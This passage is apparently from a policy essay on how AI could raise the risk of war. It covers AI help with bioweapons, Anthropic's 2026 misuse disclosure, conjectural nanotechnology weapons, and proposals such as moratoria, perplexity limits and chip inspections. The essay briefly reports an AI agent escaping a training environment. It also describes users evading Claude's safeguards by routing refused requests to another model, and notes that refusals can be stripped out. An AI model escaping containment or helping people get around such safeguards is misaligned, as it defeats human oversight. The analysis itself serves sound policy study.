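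AI could still help a state hide a biological weapons programme by reducing the number of people who need to know about it. Defectors did more than satellites to expose the Soviet programme, and an AI system running on a government's own computers is unlikely to reveal one. As an example with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 people know a programme's purpose and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing it in any year. Over 17 years, the chance that at least one does is about 82 percent. If AI did enough of the work that only 50 people had to know, the chance would fall to about 8 percent.

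For small groups, the answer depends on what researchers measure. OpenAI's o3 model correctly answered about 44 percent of the difficult questions about practical laboratory problems in the Virology Capabilities Test, which the non-profit SecureBio and its partners published in April 2025. Expert virologists averaged 22 percent on questions chosen to suit their specialities.

A model that outscores experts on a test may still be unable to make a beginner an expert. Anthropic has run controlled trials in which people had up to two days to write a plan for obtaining a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the other also had Claude. In the trial of Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, the group with Claude scored about two and a half times as high. This effect is large, but it was measured only on written plans.

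AI has helped much less with hands-on laboratory work. The research group Active Site had 153 novices spend eight weeks on harmless laboratory tasks, some with AI models from mid-2025 and the rest with only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. Physical skill therefore seems to have remained a barrier in 2025, which fits the failure of Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks.

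Models have improved a lot since then. Anthropic says its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user do dangerous biological research, but that it can no longer say this confidently about today's models. It has therefore given Claude Fable 5 and other recent models stronger safeguards, which block many biology questions whose answers have both peaceful and harmful uses. These safeguards will sometimes frustrate honest scientists, but they are a reasonable precaution, because a trial that could settle whether today's models can give such help would take months, and the model tested would probably be out of date by the end.

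### Anthropic's September 2026 disclosure

The same document describes five cases in which scientists or their suppliers used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. The users evaded Anthropic's ban on customers in certain countries and tried to disguise the purpose of their research. Anthropic believes it is the first private company to publish such evidence about its own platform.

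In one case, a company was selling covert access to American models to dozens of life scientists, some with ties to military institutions. In May 2026 Claude blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could have made a virus more dangerous. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. In another case, a researcher working for a national programme asked Claude to keep progress reports vague about what the programme was studying.

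The disclosure does not show that anyone was building a weapon. Scientists sometimes do such research to develop vaccines and treatments, and Anthropic does not claim that anyone involved meant harm. It withheld their names and countries partly to protect them and partly because it was unsure of their aims, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. People may have good reasons to hide an application from an American company, such as a ban that covers their whole country.

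Most of the people in these cases were working scientists, some with state support, so the disclosure provides little evidence about terrorists. But it suggests that some government-backed researchers find American models useful enough to go to considerable trouble to get them.

It also shows the limits of what one company can do. Anthropic closed the accounts in the May case, but the operator returned within days. The operator had also arranged for a competitor's model to receive requests that Claude refused. Safeguards therefore work much better if all the leading developers have them. They are hardest to maintain on open-weight models, which include many of China's best. Remler lists biological weapons development among the concerns that Chinese models raise.

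John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University quoted in WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), objects that AI companies are making these value judgements for the whole of society without democratic oversight. There is also a diplomatic risk, because Anthropic shared its findings on the May case with government authorities. An official who learned which country was involved might conclude that it had a weapons programme when the evidence showed only suspicious research, and the Soviet case shows how damaging such an inference can be.

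### An outbreak in the middle of a crisis

In the crisis imagined earlier, someone has wrecked an American AI laboratory's main training site and the president suspects China. Suppose that two weeks later, hospitals near San Francisco, where several leading AI companies have their offices, begin to fill with patients whose illness doctors don't recognise. The outbreak could be natural, an accident at a laboratory, an attack by a small group, or an attack by China. The president's advisers might concentrate on the last possibility because they were already thinking about China.

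Suppose a natural outbreak this alarming happens about once every ten years, so the chance in any one month is about 1 in 120. If the chance of a Chinese biological attack that month is 1 in 1,000, the chance that this outbreak is an attack is about 11 percent. If anger about the training site leads the advisers to put the chance of an attack at 1 in 100, the result rises to about 55 percent, even though nothing about the patients or the disease has changed. These inputs are invented, and they leave out accidents and attacks by small groups, which would lower both results.

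Investigators might need years to establish whether an outbreak was an attack and who was responsible. Anthropic notes that a deliberate release of a disease that already circulates in nature would be hard to tell from an ordinary outbreak. A natural outbreak could also be mistaken for an attack. In 1979 a leak from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected Western scientists found this plausible until after the Cold War. After biological attacks killed five people in the United States in 2001, some commentators quickly blamed Iraq. The FBI spent nearly seven years on the case before concluding that the culprit was an American government scientist.

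Covid-19 is a more encouraging precedent. American intelligence agencies still disagree about whether the virus came from nature or from a laboratory accident, and in 2020 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the US Army might have brought it to Wuhan. The accusations damaged relations, but neither country used force. However, American agencies agreed that China had not developed the virus as a weapon, and the outbreak did not follow the destruction of an American data centre, as one during an AI conflict might.

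A president trying to find out whether an outbreak was natural may also have fewer specialists to ask now. War on the Rocks reports that the Trump administration has cut or closed several offices that dealt with unconventional weapons, including the National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center and the FBI's directorate for weapons of mass destruction.

A false accusation of a biological attack could lead to nuclear war. The United States has no biological weapons to retaliate with, and it has never ruled out nuclear retaliation for a biological attack by a nuclear-armed state. If China were innocent, it might see an American accusation as an excuse for a first strike and begin dispersing its missiles, which Washington could then take as a sign of guilt.

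A president would have little military reason to hurry, however. Doctors would isolate and treat patients in much the same way whatever had caused the outbreak, and retaliating would not help the sick. Disease also doesn't destroy missiles in their silos, so the president could still retaliate later. The main exception would be an illness that spread among national leaders or the crews of nuclear submarines, because the government might think an enemy was trying to paralyse it before a larger attack. Something similar happened in 2020, when Covid-19 put an American aircraft carrier out of action for weeks and later sent President Trump to hospital, but the United States kept its submarines on patrol and no enemy attacked.

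## Nanotechnology weapons: what exists and what is conjecture

Unlike biological weapons, nanotechnology weapons have almost no record to study. Nanotechnology means work with structures between about 0.1 and 100 nanometres across. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, and a strand of DNA is about two nanometres wide. This definition is so broad that a writer can easily make the threat sound either proven or absurd.

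In his 2017 book *Nanoweapons*, the physicist Louis Del Monte defines a nanoweapon as any military technology that exploits nanotechnology. A reviewer in *Strategic Studies Quarterly* objects that this would include a desktop computer in a military finance office, and perhaps a ship with an anti-rust coating, as well as the self-replicating robots that worry Del Monte most. Del Monte bases his alarm partly on a ranking from an informal poll at a 2008 Oxford conference, where the median guess was a 5 percent chance that nanotechnology weapons would wipe out humanity by 2100.

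It makes more sense to sort the claims into three groups.

| Group | Examples | State in late 2026 | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanomaterials | Computer chips, coatings, light composites | In military use for years | Very high that they exist, and high that they are not weapons of mass destruction |
| Very small machines and sensors | Insect-sized drones, scattered sensors | Prototypes | High that they will improve, low about when they will matter in a war |
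| Molecular manufacturing and self-replicating machines | Tiny factories that build weapons and more factories | Nobody has publicly shown one | Low about whether anyone ever could |

### Materials and small machines

Nanomaterials mostly improve existing weapons. In 2011, for example, Lockheed Martin said it would use a composite containing carbon nanotubes in the wingtips of its F-35 fighter. A lighter aircraft may help win a battle, but it doesn't give a losing state a new way to threaten cities.

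*Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control* (2005), by the German physicist Jürgen Altmann, is the most careful early survey of military uses. Altmann found that between a quarter and a third of US federal spending on nanotechnology went to military research. He expected lighter vehicles, tiny sensors and robots less than a millimetre long, but no marked change in nuclear weapons, and he thought most applications were at least ten years away. He also feared new agents that would attack particular organs or genetic patterns, but these would be chemical and biological weapons, which existing treaties already ban.

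Altmann's 2006 book estimated that extremely small robots, missiles and satellites, implants in soldiers' bodies and autonomous fighting systems were ten to twenty years away, according to a summary published by the Bochum Verification Project. Twenty years later, small satellites and drones that can steer themselves to a target exist, largely because of cheap electronics and better software, but armies of insect-sized robots do not.

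The main obstacle for very small machines is power. In June 2025 Chinese state television showed a mosquito-sized drone made at a military university, but a machine that small can carry hardly any battery. When Harvard researchers flew an insect-sized robot without a wire in 2019, it stayed up for less than a second and needed light several times brighter than sunlight. Small sensors might still help an attacker find mobile missile launchers, if someone could scatter them in the forests where the launchers hide and they could send back data without being detected.

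### The argument for danger

The most frightening claims begin with the American engineer Eric Drexler. In *Engines of Creation* (1986) he imagined "assemblers", molecular machines that would build things by placing reactive molecules precisely. An assembler could build another assembler, so their numbers could double repeatedly. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) quotes Drexler's warning that these machines, together with thinking machines, posed "basic threats to people and to life on Earth".

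Drexler later preferred factories small enough to fit on a desk to swarms of free-roaming assemblers. This makes an accident less likely, because a factory can't spread through the environment and consume it. The military danger remains, since a factory that can make more factories can also make weapons. By 2003 Drexler was arguing that a country that failed to develop the technology would in effect be disarming itself.

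In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Mark Gubrud (1997) argued that self-copying factories would let a state multiply its arsenal in days, so whoever started first would gain a large advantage. A state that feared it was slightly behind might start early and in secret. Once its rival noticed, the state would feel pressure to use its advantage before losing it. A stronger state might also attack a rival that was catching up. Even two equal forces would be unstable if they were mixed together at sea or in orbit, because whichever fired first could destroy much of the other.

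This argument depends heavily on how fast the factories double in number. If both arsenals double every *T* and one side has a head start of *h*, that side will have 2^(*h*/*T*) times as many weapons as the other until its growth hits a limit. Gubrud suggested that a mature system might copy itself in about 15 minutes, which would turn a head start of one hour into an advantage of 16 to one. If doubling took a year, a head start of a month would give an advantage of only 6 percent, which would be little reason to start a war.

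Gubrud applied the same reasoning to AI without nanotechnology. If AI could replace people in mines, factories and armies, ordinary industry could also copy itself, though much more slowly. His argument for a sudden arms race could therefore hold even if assemblers turn out to be impossible, but the pressure to strike first would be weaker.

He also described ways of overcoming nuclear deterrence, such as insect-sized devices that would secretly disable missiles, or so many sensors in the sea that no large submarine could hide. He did not think any country was likely to get far enough ahead to do this. But he expected rivals to fear it anyway, and thought a nuclear power that was falling behind might respond by building more nuclear weapons, which it already knows how to do.

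Trade might do less to restrain such a race. *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, argues that countries able to make everything they need would have less reason to stay on good terms, and would probably not settle into a stable balance like the one between the nuclear powers in the Cold War.

In *The Dangerous Future of the Nuclear War*, Alexey Turchin expects advanced nanotechnology to let states build large nuclear arsenals quickly, with AI helping to design and manufacture the weapons and plan their use. The fall in the number of warheads since the 1980s might then be temporary. Such a rapid buildup seems doubtful, at least through nanotechnology, because molecular machines would rearrange atoms but could not turn one element into another, so states would still need scarce nuclear material. Turchin also considers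 the objection that if AGI or advanced nanotechnology comes very soon, there will be no time to develop new nuclear weapons.

### Is molecular manufacturing possible?

Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued that assemblers were impossible because their fingers would be too fat to handle single atoms and too sticky to let go of them. Drexler replied that his machines had no such fingers and would position whole molecules, much as enzymes do. Smalley answered that enzymes need water, and that nothing working in water could make a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. Drexler said he meant something more like a factory, with conveyors instead of liquid. Smalley doubted that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably that way.

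The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), requested by Congress, found that molecules which arrange themselves could already make useful materials and simple devices. The council could not predict how fast, accurate or efficient a molecular factory might become, because nobody had demonstrated many of the key ideas. A computer model can show that a structure would be stable without showing how to build it. The council compared work like Drexler's with Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets. Tsiolkovsky was right, but the first satellite did not fly until 54 years after his paper.

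There is now some experimental evidence. CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company partly funded by the Canadian government, uses a modified microscope to move single atoms by pressing molecules against a silicon surface and pulling them away. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam et al., December 2025) reports removing a chosen hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 trials. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert et al., May 2026) describes an X-shaped pattern of 18 carbon atoms, placed two at a time at four degrees above absolute zero. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin et al., June 2026) reports structures made by removing about ten silicon atoms in sequence.

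These results count against Smalley's broadest claim, because the reactions work on dry surfaces in a vacuum, without anything like an enzyme. But so far very few such reactions have been shown to work. Drexler predicted millions of reactions a second with the reliability of a computer, and nobody has come close.

Reliability is a big problem. In experiments by Cowie and colleagues, the different kinds of step succeeded 84 to 97 percent of the time. Even at 97 percent, a sequence of 100 steps would go perfectly only about 5 percent of the time. Researchers can sometimes fix mistakes, and Blue and colleagues removed stray atoms as a first form of error correction. But even a bacterium, a fairly simple thing that can copy itself, has roughly 100 billion atoms, and a machine placing one atom per second would need about 3,000 years to place that many. Supporters of molecular manufacturing would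 say this is why they want many machines working in parallel, but the first machines would have to be built without that help.

Molecular manufacturing may still be possible. Altmann thought it deserved to be taken seriously because it doesn't obviously break any law of nature, and the recent experiments somewhat strengthen that view. But those experiments are a very long way from a factory, let alone a weapon, and the company's papers discuss electronics and quantum devices.

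### Could AI bring it much sooner?

AI could probably help most with design. The first molecular tool that Blue and colleagues used was unpredictable. In one series of 197 attempts, it left carbon on the surface 107 times, and it often removed silicon instead. They then changed a single atom at the tool's core and shortened its legs, and the new version removed silicon in all 163 attempts. A good AI system might search through thousands of such changes in a day.

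The same experiments show why somebody would still have to test the designs. The calculations gave two important chemical bonds almost the same strength, so the researchers could not reliably predict which one would break and had to find out by experiment. Each attempt requires a very clean, very cold microscope and new images to check what happened.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that developing a molecular factory would take 20 years, half spent on thinking and half on experiments and construction. If AI made only the thinking 100 times faster, the work would still take about ten years. If AI also doubled the speed of the physical work, it would take about five. AI could shorten the work further by reducing the number of experiments needed, running many microscopes at once, or finding an easier route that starts from proteins, which cells already make. A surprisingly fast programme is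 therefore possible, but getting from an idea to a large arsenal in a few weeks is very hard to believe.

A foreign government might not be able to monitor such a programme. Satellites can count missile silos, but a laboratory full of microscopes looks much like any other laboratory. Making millions of weapons would be harder to hide, because it would take a lot of energy and raw materials. But if factories doubled as fast as Gubrud imagined, a rival might notice the build-up too late to respond. That would recreate the commitment problem, because a promise not to start a build-up would be hard to trust.

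### How much this adds to the danger

Nanotechnology adds very little to the risk of a catastrophic war today. Better materials and small sensors add slightly to that risk, mainly because the sensors might one day make nuclear forces easier to find. Self-replicating weapons add nothing directly, because nobody has any, and no major government has shown any public sign of planning a war around them.

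Conjectural nanotechnology weapons could still matter if leaders believed they were real, because a false belief can make a preventive attack look as worthwhile as a true belief can. A report that a rival's AI had designed a molecular weapon would be hard to disprove, and a government that already feared the AI might accept it.

Something like this happened with President Ronald Reagan's planned shield against nuclear missiles, known as Star Wars. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, discussed getting rid of all their nuclear weapons. The talks failed because Gorbachev insisted on confining work on the shield to the laboratory, although no working shield existed. Soviet scientists argued that cheap countermeasures could defeat it, and in February 1987 Gorbachev stopped requiring limits on the shield as a condition for an agreement on medium-range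 missiles, which the two countries signed that December. Chemists could now give a frightened government similar advice about molecular weapons, though they would be less sure what a rival was doing in secret.

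## Agreements that would lower the stakes of the AI race

Scientists helped calm Gorbachev's fear of Star Wars, but they could do less to reassure a government that fears a rival's superintelligence, because that fear is partly about what the rival would do with so much power. Several proposals try to make a rival's superintelligence less frightening, or to slow the race or turn it into a shared effort so that nobody loses badly. Most address the second link in the path to war, the fear of permanent inferiority.

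### Promises of restraint

The United States could promise China never to use superintelligence to destroy or subjugate it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask what would make China believe such a promise. China would fear what they call "trampling", the use of a decisive strategic advantage to threaten another country's survival. Their strategy would let the United States keep its lead in AI as long as it showed that it would not trample anyone.

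The main difficulty with such agreements is the commitment problem. If advanced AI made the United States far more powerful than China, China could no longer punish it for breaking a promise. New leaders may also abandon promises their predecessors made. In 1994 Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders when Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and 20 years later Russia seized Crimea. The United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran after a change of president, although inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping to it.

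A government can try to prove its sincerity with a *costly signal*, an action that would be too expensive for a government that was bluffing. Patell and Guest consider four kinds of cost:

- A government *ties its hands* if it will pay a price for breaking its word, such as the loss of its reputation after a public pledge.
- It pays a *sunk cost* now, whatever it does later. Mobilising troops is an example.
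- It pays an *instalment cost* later, again whatever it does. The upkeep of a foreign base is an example.
- It pays a *reducible cost* now but gets some of it back by behaving well, as a tenant does with a deposit.

Sunk and instalment costs are poor signals of peaceful intent. A government that secretly planned to dominate its rivals would have even more reason than a peaceful one to avoid an early attack by them, so it would make the same sacrifices and wait. Tying hands works only if the penalty for breaking a promise is larger than the gain from domination. If a government expected to gain 100 from domination, losing a reputation worth 30 would not stop it. American voters also might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China.

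A more promising agreement would have the United States keep many of its AI chips, as a deposit, in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. Both sides could count the chips, which makes a deposit much easier to verify than a promise about intentions. But the chips might be worth little compared with world domination, and an aggressive superpower could try to take them back by force. Chips abroad may also be easier for others to attack, as Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf show.

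Patell and Guest also discuss *foreclosure guarantees*, which would make trampling impossible or nearly so. American developers could build AI that can't design decisive weapons, or that refuses to. They could start by writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. This would be easy, but it would fall far short of a guarantee, since users often get models to do things their developers tried to forbid. AI that only helps with ordinary science might still produce discoveries with military uses. The guarantee would also have to bind every later model the AI helped build, and a model designed to preserve its principles forever would be dangerous if those principles were wrong.

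Changes in American law might help a little. Congress could demand a say before any first strike, including a covert one, but the wording of the law would matter. A 2014 bill on war powers applied to combat operations lasting more than a week and involving members of the armed forces, so it might not have covered an automated attack that was over in an hour. Stricter oversight of secret AI weapons could also alarm China by suggesting that such weapons were on the way.

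Even partial reassurance could prevent a war. China would face American domination only if a decisive advantage is possible, the United States gets one, and it uses that advantage to trample China. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Beijing puts these chances at 90, 80 and 70 percent. Its belief that it faces domination, *b* in the decision rule for preventive attacks, is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50 percent. The alarmed government in the earlier example attacked only if *b* was above one third. Reducing the last chance from 70 to 45 percent would lower *b* to about 32 percent, just below that threshold, though Washington wouldn't know how close Beijing had been to attacking.

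### Resilience instead of threats

Under Mazarr's proposal, "Resilient Equilibrium", China and the United States would formally promise not to attack each other's AI, watch each other's progress closely, and invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind. Above all, each would make its computers, power grid and society hard to cripple. This is roughly the opposite of MAIM, under which rivals keep the peace by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. In his view, nuclear deterrence kept the peace because neither superpower could win by striking first, whereas MAIM would make striking first the official policy.

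Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also take inspiration from the Cold War in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to prepare defences against new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy is meant to avoid a disaster whichever way the race to AGI goes, and to leave American leaders with as many options as possible afterwards. It is not meant to win the race or slow it down.

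These proposals mainly affect the third link, the decision to attack, because an attack on a resilient industry is less likely to succeed. Their practical advantage over most of the other proposals is that the United States or China could start now without the other's agreement. Better protection for one country's data centres would also do little to threaten the other.

Resilience does less to reduce the fear of being dominated. If American AI were racing ahead, hardening American data centres would leave Beijing just as afraid and with fewer ways to prevent domination. Mazarr is less worried about this because he expects gradual progress. If he is wrong, his strategy relies heavily on both countries staying roughly level.

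Protecting data centres also conflicts with reassuring rivals, as Karl Mueller points out in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Hiding and scattering them makes them harder to bomb but also harder to inspect. Foreign inspectors might need a complete list of sites, which would help anyone planning an attack. Nobody can check in advance whether a promise not to attack will be kept.

### A moratorium on superintelligence

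In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Critics usually reply that each country would do better by continuing to develop it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to find when this is true.

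Two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that wins safely gets a payoff of 1, and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. If the winner raced, there is a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe that lowers each state's payoff by *C*. A winner that paused runs no such risk. Roussel and colleagues base the 15 percent figure on surveys of AI researchers. Racing against a paused rival improves a state's chance of winning, especially when the uncertainty about the race, σ, is small.

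Let *P* be a state's chance of winning when both make the same choice, *s* = 0.85 the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe, and *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ. A state will keep to a pause that its rival is also keeping if

*C* ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × (1 − *P*) − 1.

It will pause even if its rival races if

*C* ≥ [*sW*/(1 − *s*)] × (e^*B* − 1) × (1 − *P*) − 1.

The table applies these formulas to two equally strong states, so *P* is one half.

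| Assumptions | A mutual pause is stable if *C* is at least | Pausing is best whatever the rival does if *C* is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (*W* = 1), low uncertainty (σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller prize (*W* = 0.7), low uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if a catastrophe would be less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each will pause if it trusts the other to pause, as in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. Above 8.9, each should pause even if the other doesn't. Many people would consider human extinction far more than nine times as bad as winning would be good. No government has stopped, so governments presumably think the chance of catastrophe is much lower than 15 percent, or haven't thought about it this way.

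The model's results are less encouraging when one state is well ahead. When *C* is 2, the winner takes all and uncertainty is low, two equal states could keep a mutual pause. But if one state has an 88 percent chance of winning, it will pause for safety while the other races to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion". This result is a bad sign for a deal today, because China is behind and might be more tempted to cheat.

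Under a "pause" in this model, one of the two states still ends up with superintelligence, so the pause is closer to an agreement to develop it very carefully, without any risk of an accident, than to a lasting ban. The model leaves out inspections and attacks. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that real governments would make many decisions over time, disagree about the danger and worry about the next election.

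They argue that fear of losing control of AI is growing, which would make a moratorium more likely. They have good evidence that this fear is growing among researchers and the public. Their evidence about governments is weaker because it consists mostly of steps taken in 2023 and 2024, such as President Biden's executive order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

If both countries kept to a moratorium, it would break the second link better than any promise about how to use superintelligence, because neither would have superintelligence to misuse. The moratorium could fail if either country kept working on superintelligence in secret, or if either government stopped believing in the danger.

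### An AI cartel

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubt that states could agree to limit AI itself, because governments would refuse the inspections that an agreement would need. Inspectors who studied an AI model thoroughly enough to rule out military use might learn its algorithms, its training data and the weaknesses of every weapon that relied on it. Inspectors at a nuclear power station, by contrast, learn little about a country's tanks and aircraft.

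One proposal is for leading states and companies to form a cartel that would keep military AI visibly separate from civilian AI. Members might put digital watermarks in military systems, run them on special chips and isolated networks, and require them to produce explanations for their decisions. Auditors would check for these features. Countries that wanted advanced military AI from a member would have to adopt the same rules, much as countries that want nuclear technology from the Nuclear Suppliers Group must accept safeguards.

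Companies might join an agreement for commercial reasons. Certified wood sells for more than uncertified, and American chemical firms supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because staying outside it could have cost them $600 million a year in sales. Governments are large customers for AI, so they could similarly reward companies that join and penalize those that don't.

Separating military and civilian AI would probably help most at the fourth link, where a limited attack comes to threaten a country's armed forces, because attackers could more easily avoid military systems. But the markings used to tell the two apart could also help an enemy find the military systems. The agreement also would not affect the race to superintelligence, since a company could build one in an entirely civilian data centre.

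Vaynman and Volpe argue that the cartel would work only if secret cheating brought a short lead and a limited advantage, and if the rules didn't force companies to reveal valuable secrets. If the first country to reach AGI could overwhelm everyone else, cheating would be too tempting. The cartel therefore suits a world in which AI advances steadily and rivals stay close. A preventive attack is also least likely under those conditions.

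### Limits proposed by the companies

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents such limits as a way to keep people in control of their future. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check on the companies, or what would happen to one that broke the rules.

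They suggest using *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of eight predicts the next word about as well as someone guessing among eight equally likely words, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's scores a week earlier.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's scores too and offered to work on shared measures, but thought perplexity had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It misses much of what makes a model capable, because it takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A limit on perplexity would push companies to do more of that later training. A company could also easily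 game the limit by reporting its score on text that its model predicts poorly, which would keep the score high, so inspectors would need to choose the text and run the test themselves.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence about how much progress a limit would miss. Among downloadable reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index rose 52 percent as fast as they did for the best open models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. If the same were true of the leading American models, progress that now takes a year would take about two years under a limit. It might take less, because companies would put more effort into whatever the limit didn't cover. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies.

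Halving the pace of progress would still be valuable if governments used the extra time. A worried rival would have longer to catch up, gather intelligence or negotiate. But an agreement among American companies would not bind Chinese ones, and the 2026 summits between the American and Chinese presidents have produced no public limit of this kind. China might welcome an American slowdown, which would shrink the US lead.

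The companies have already accepted some delay voluntarily. OpenAI says it paused work on its most capable models in September after an AI agent escaped from a training environment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on the same day as Altman's proposal, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Anthropic is delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. These delays cost money, so they are better evidence of sincerity than a blog post, but Beijing can learn little from them about what the American government intends.

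### What inspectors could count and what they would miss

Before China could trust an American guarantee, it would need to verify that the known American models were as limited as the United States said, and that there were no dangerous models China didn't know about. Patell and Guest think both would be very hard to establish. Inspectors would also need to know that nobody had altered a model after they tested it, for example by removing its refusals of harmful requests.

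Chips are the easiest thing to check. Only a few factories make the most advanced ones, so an agreement could require factories to register each chip and owners to show where it is. Satellites and electricity records can reveal large data centres. Counting would work less well for the millions of chips sold before such a register existed, especially smuggled ones.

Inspectors inside a data centre could look for a large training run. Training a model from scratch keeps thousands of chips exchanging data for weeks, whereas serving customers involves many separate jobs. Reinforcement learning is harder to spot because much of the computation goes into generating answers, as it does when serving customers.

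Suppose a country has 100 declared data centres and hides a forbidden project in one of them for six months. If inspectors visit ten sites at random each month and would always recognise the project, they have a 47 percent chance of finding it in time (1 − 0.9⁶). They would almost certainly find a project spread over ten sites. Inspections are therefore better at stopping a large national project than a small one.

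Better algorithms make small projects more dangerous. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take only 12,500 in two years. If an agreement required inspections only at sites with more than 20,000 chips, a site could train that model without being inspected after about 19 months. Negotiators could lower the threshold regularly, but inspectors would have to visit far more sites, and the threshold could still be too high if a secret laboratory had made improvements that nobody outside knew about.

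Measuring perplexity could catch some of this progress, because better training methods lower perplexity even when the number of chips stays the same. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commenter from the testing organisation METR who, for this reason, prefers measuring perplexity to measuring computing power alone. But inspectors can measure only the models they know about.

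Chips might eventually enforce some rules automatically. Engineers have proposed hardware that would block forbidden kinds of work, but Patell and Guest cite an estimate that it could take several years to develop. Until then, counting chips would mostly help ease fears that a rival is secretly building an enormous data centre, and would be much less useful against fears that its scientists have made a breakthrough.

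### Sharing ownership and benefits

Another approach is to guarantee each side more than it could expect from war. In the earlier bargaining example, state 2 attacked because it could expect 54 percent of the benefits from fighting now but only 19 percent once state 1 had a new weapon. If state 1 could irrevocably guarantee 55 percent to state 2, it would keep 45 percent for itself, which is more than the 36 percent it could expect from a war. The difficulty is making the guarantee irrevocable.

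Superintelligence might also greatly increase the total wealth to be shared. If it multiplied the world's wealth by ten, even a 19 percent share would be worth almost twice as much as all the world's wealth today. A government that cared mainly about living standards might happily wait for its share, but one that cared about its rank or survival, or that expected to build superintelligence itself after winning the war, might not.

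The leading country could guarantee other countries access to its models, or a share of the profits and medical discoveries. Access is fairly easy to check, since a customer notices when the service stops, but it is also easy to withdraw. Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks rewards work best when they continue over time and depend on good behaviour. A leader that relied on its rivals for something in return, such as minerals or manufactured parts, would have more reason to keep its promises.

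A joint project would go further. American and Chinese scientists might build the most advanced models together, in data centres that neither country could operate alone. The International Space Station is an encouraging precedent, because Russia and the United States still run it together despite the war in Ukraine, and each depends on the other's equipment. But a space station gives neither country much power over the other. In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States proposed international ownership of the most dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the new system was working.

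Joint AI research could fail in the same way, if the country ahead insisted on keeping its own models until it trusted its partner. Either partner could also use what it learned from the shared project in a secret one. Mueller warns that sharing technology may make a rival less suspicious but more able to attack. He suggests that even a multinational project without China might reassure Beijing a little, if America's allies seemed likely to restrain the project. This would be easier to arrange than a project with China, but Beijing might be just as likely to see it as a hostile alliance.

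The broadest proposal comes from Elias Carayannis and John Draper, who published *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty to constrain the risk of war from a militarised artificial superintelligence* in 2022. They worry that a state might use superintelligence to conquer the world, or that superintelligence might wage war on its own behalf. Their treaty would help end existing wars and prevent new ones, and a separate convention would cover AI and cyberweapons. They hope that a world that had formally renounced war would influence the states building superintelligence and the superintelligence itself.

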